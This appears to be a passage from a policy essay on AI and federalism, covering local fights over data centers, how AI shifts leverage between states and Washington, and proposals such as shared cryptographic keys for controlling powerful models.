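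Refusing a new data center also doesn't affect those already running, and the developer can often build elsewhere. A town that accepts the project collects the taxes its neighbor gave up, so states are tempted to stand aside, as in Weingast's coordination game. Umatilla, Oregon, has more than 20 data center projects operating or under development. After Oregon's governor paused permits statewide, the city council declared a state of emergency over the lost revenue and threatened legal action, according to Heatmap's *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency* (2026). Cities that want to refuse data centers can meet resistance from state officials. A state senator has promised a legal challenge to the ban in San Marcos, the first Texas city to adopt one, according to Hallas's *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge* (2026). Developers have also begun suing localities.

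Congress could override local decisions. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) points to the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which limited local governments' power to block cell towers through zoning. Congress had not passed a similar law for data centers by September 2026. News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026) reports that the House had approved a bill that would only require state regulators to consider charging data centers for their electricity, and that there was no agreement on what to do next.

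The president has tried other routes. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), an executive order, sped up federal permits and told agencies to offer sites on federal land, where states have less control. Moltzen (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Backs Musk in Data Center Fight against NAACP* that the administration also asked to join a lawsuit that the NAACP, a civil rights organization, had brought over xAI's data center in South Memphis, arguing that the military needed the site. The president still wanted governors' help. Rowe (2026) reported in *WATCH LIVE* that in July he was preparing to announce that 23 governors had signed a pledge to protect households from data center costs.

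### When equal access helps the weaker side

The national government can buy the same AI as the states and usually has more money to spend on it. Suppose a state has 5 lawyers working on a dispute and the national government has 100. If AI adds the work of 50 lawyers to each side, the national government's 20-to-1 advantage falls to less than 3 to 1. If AI makes every lawyer 10 times as productive, the advantage stays at 20 to 1. If a better model makes the national government's lawyers 20 times as productive while the state's become only 10 times as productive, the advantage grows to 40 to 1.

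AI is most likely to narrow the gap between Washington and the states on tasks that a state can finish on its own. A state that wants to challenge a 1,000-page regulation has to find its errors before a deadline. Once it has found them, it does not matter much that Washington could have assigned a hundred times as many AI agents to the same document. An open-weight model a year behind the best ones may be good enough, and a state that waits for one pays much less.

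In computer security, though, success depends on how good the opponent is, so a model that was excellent last year may not protect a state's voter files from this year's best attacker. Surveillance also favors the national government, which has more data to search and can follow people across state lines. Dedyaev argues that differences in resources do not fully explain why national agencies use AI mostly for enforcement and cities mostly for services. If this pattern is general, cheaper AI could help cities answer residents' questions and help national agencies find people they want to arrest.

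AI can also improve a state's work while reducing its leverage over the national government. When AI reduces the labor and money both governments need for casework, the state's refusal to lend caseworkers hinders the national government less. The state then has to rely more on courts, elections and the powers that only it can legally exercise.

### Stronger states as stronger oppressors

A more capable state government could also do more harm to its own residents. Louisiana's segregationists needed many willing registrars and private groups to purge Black voters in the 1950s. A state with a good AI model would need fewer willing officials, because the model could examine every registration in a day and produce a plausible reason that didn't mention race to challenge each one the state wanted to remove. If the state ran an open-weight model on its own computers, no company could prevent this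 by denying it access to the model.

The same tools would help people expose the abuse. When Judge Wisdom ruled against Louisiana in 1963, he relied on registration records from many parishes. AI could compare every accepted and rejected application in a state, and a small civil rights group could afford the analysis. But the group would first have to get the records. The authoritarian governors Gibson describes survived partly by keeping outsiders from seeing or influencing what happened in their provinces, and a state that controls its own data and computers can do this more easily. Independence from Washington is safer where national law still lets courts and residents inspect how a state uses its AI.

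### Proposals for dividing control

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth center of power, alongside people, the state and enterprises. It argues that AI now shapes decisions on a scale comparable to an institution, but does not claim that AI is a person. It borrows from federalism and the separation of powers to propose several overlapping authorities that check each other. This arrangement would slow decisions and give companies more rules to follow. The framework also treats government as a single actor, so it does not by itself settle which powers should belong to a governor and which to a president.

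In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended making CalCompute a publicly owned system on which independent researchers could test advanced models, StateScoop reports. A state could then check a developer's safety claims without relying on the developer or a national agency. A surcharge on the fees that developers pay to outside verification organizations would fund the system. This would spare taxpayers some of the cost, but the budget would shrink if developers bought less verification. Researchers would also still need developers' permission to test models whose files are secret.

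Governments could also share control of a single powerful system. Davidson and colleagues propose that several people should have to approve what military AI does, and governors could be given a similar say. Cryptography could enforce this. In 1979 Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret key into *n* pieces so that any *k* of them can rebuild it, while *k* − 1 pieces reveal nothing. Suppose the national government and four states each held one piece of the key to a model, and any three could unlock it. If a would-be dictator had a 20 percent chance of controlling each holder, independently of the others, the chance of controlling at least three would be about 6 percent. But controlling one holder might bring control of others from the same party, and the chance could then be close to 20 percent again.

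Sharing the key would also let states block legitimate uses. If each holder had a 10 percent chance of being unreachable or refusing in an emergency, at least three of the five pieces would be available 99 percent of the time. Requiring all five would lower that to 59 percent. The key also protects only the locked files. Once the holders open the model and load it onto a computer, whoever runs that computer may be able to copy it, so the governments would have to share the guards and engineers as well.
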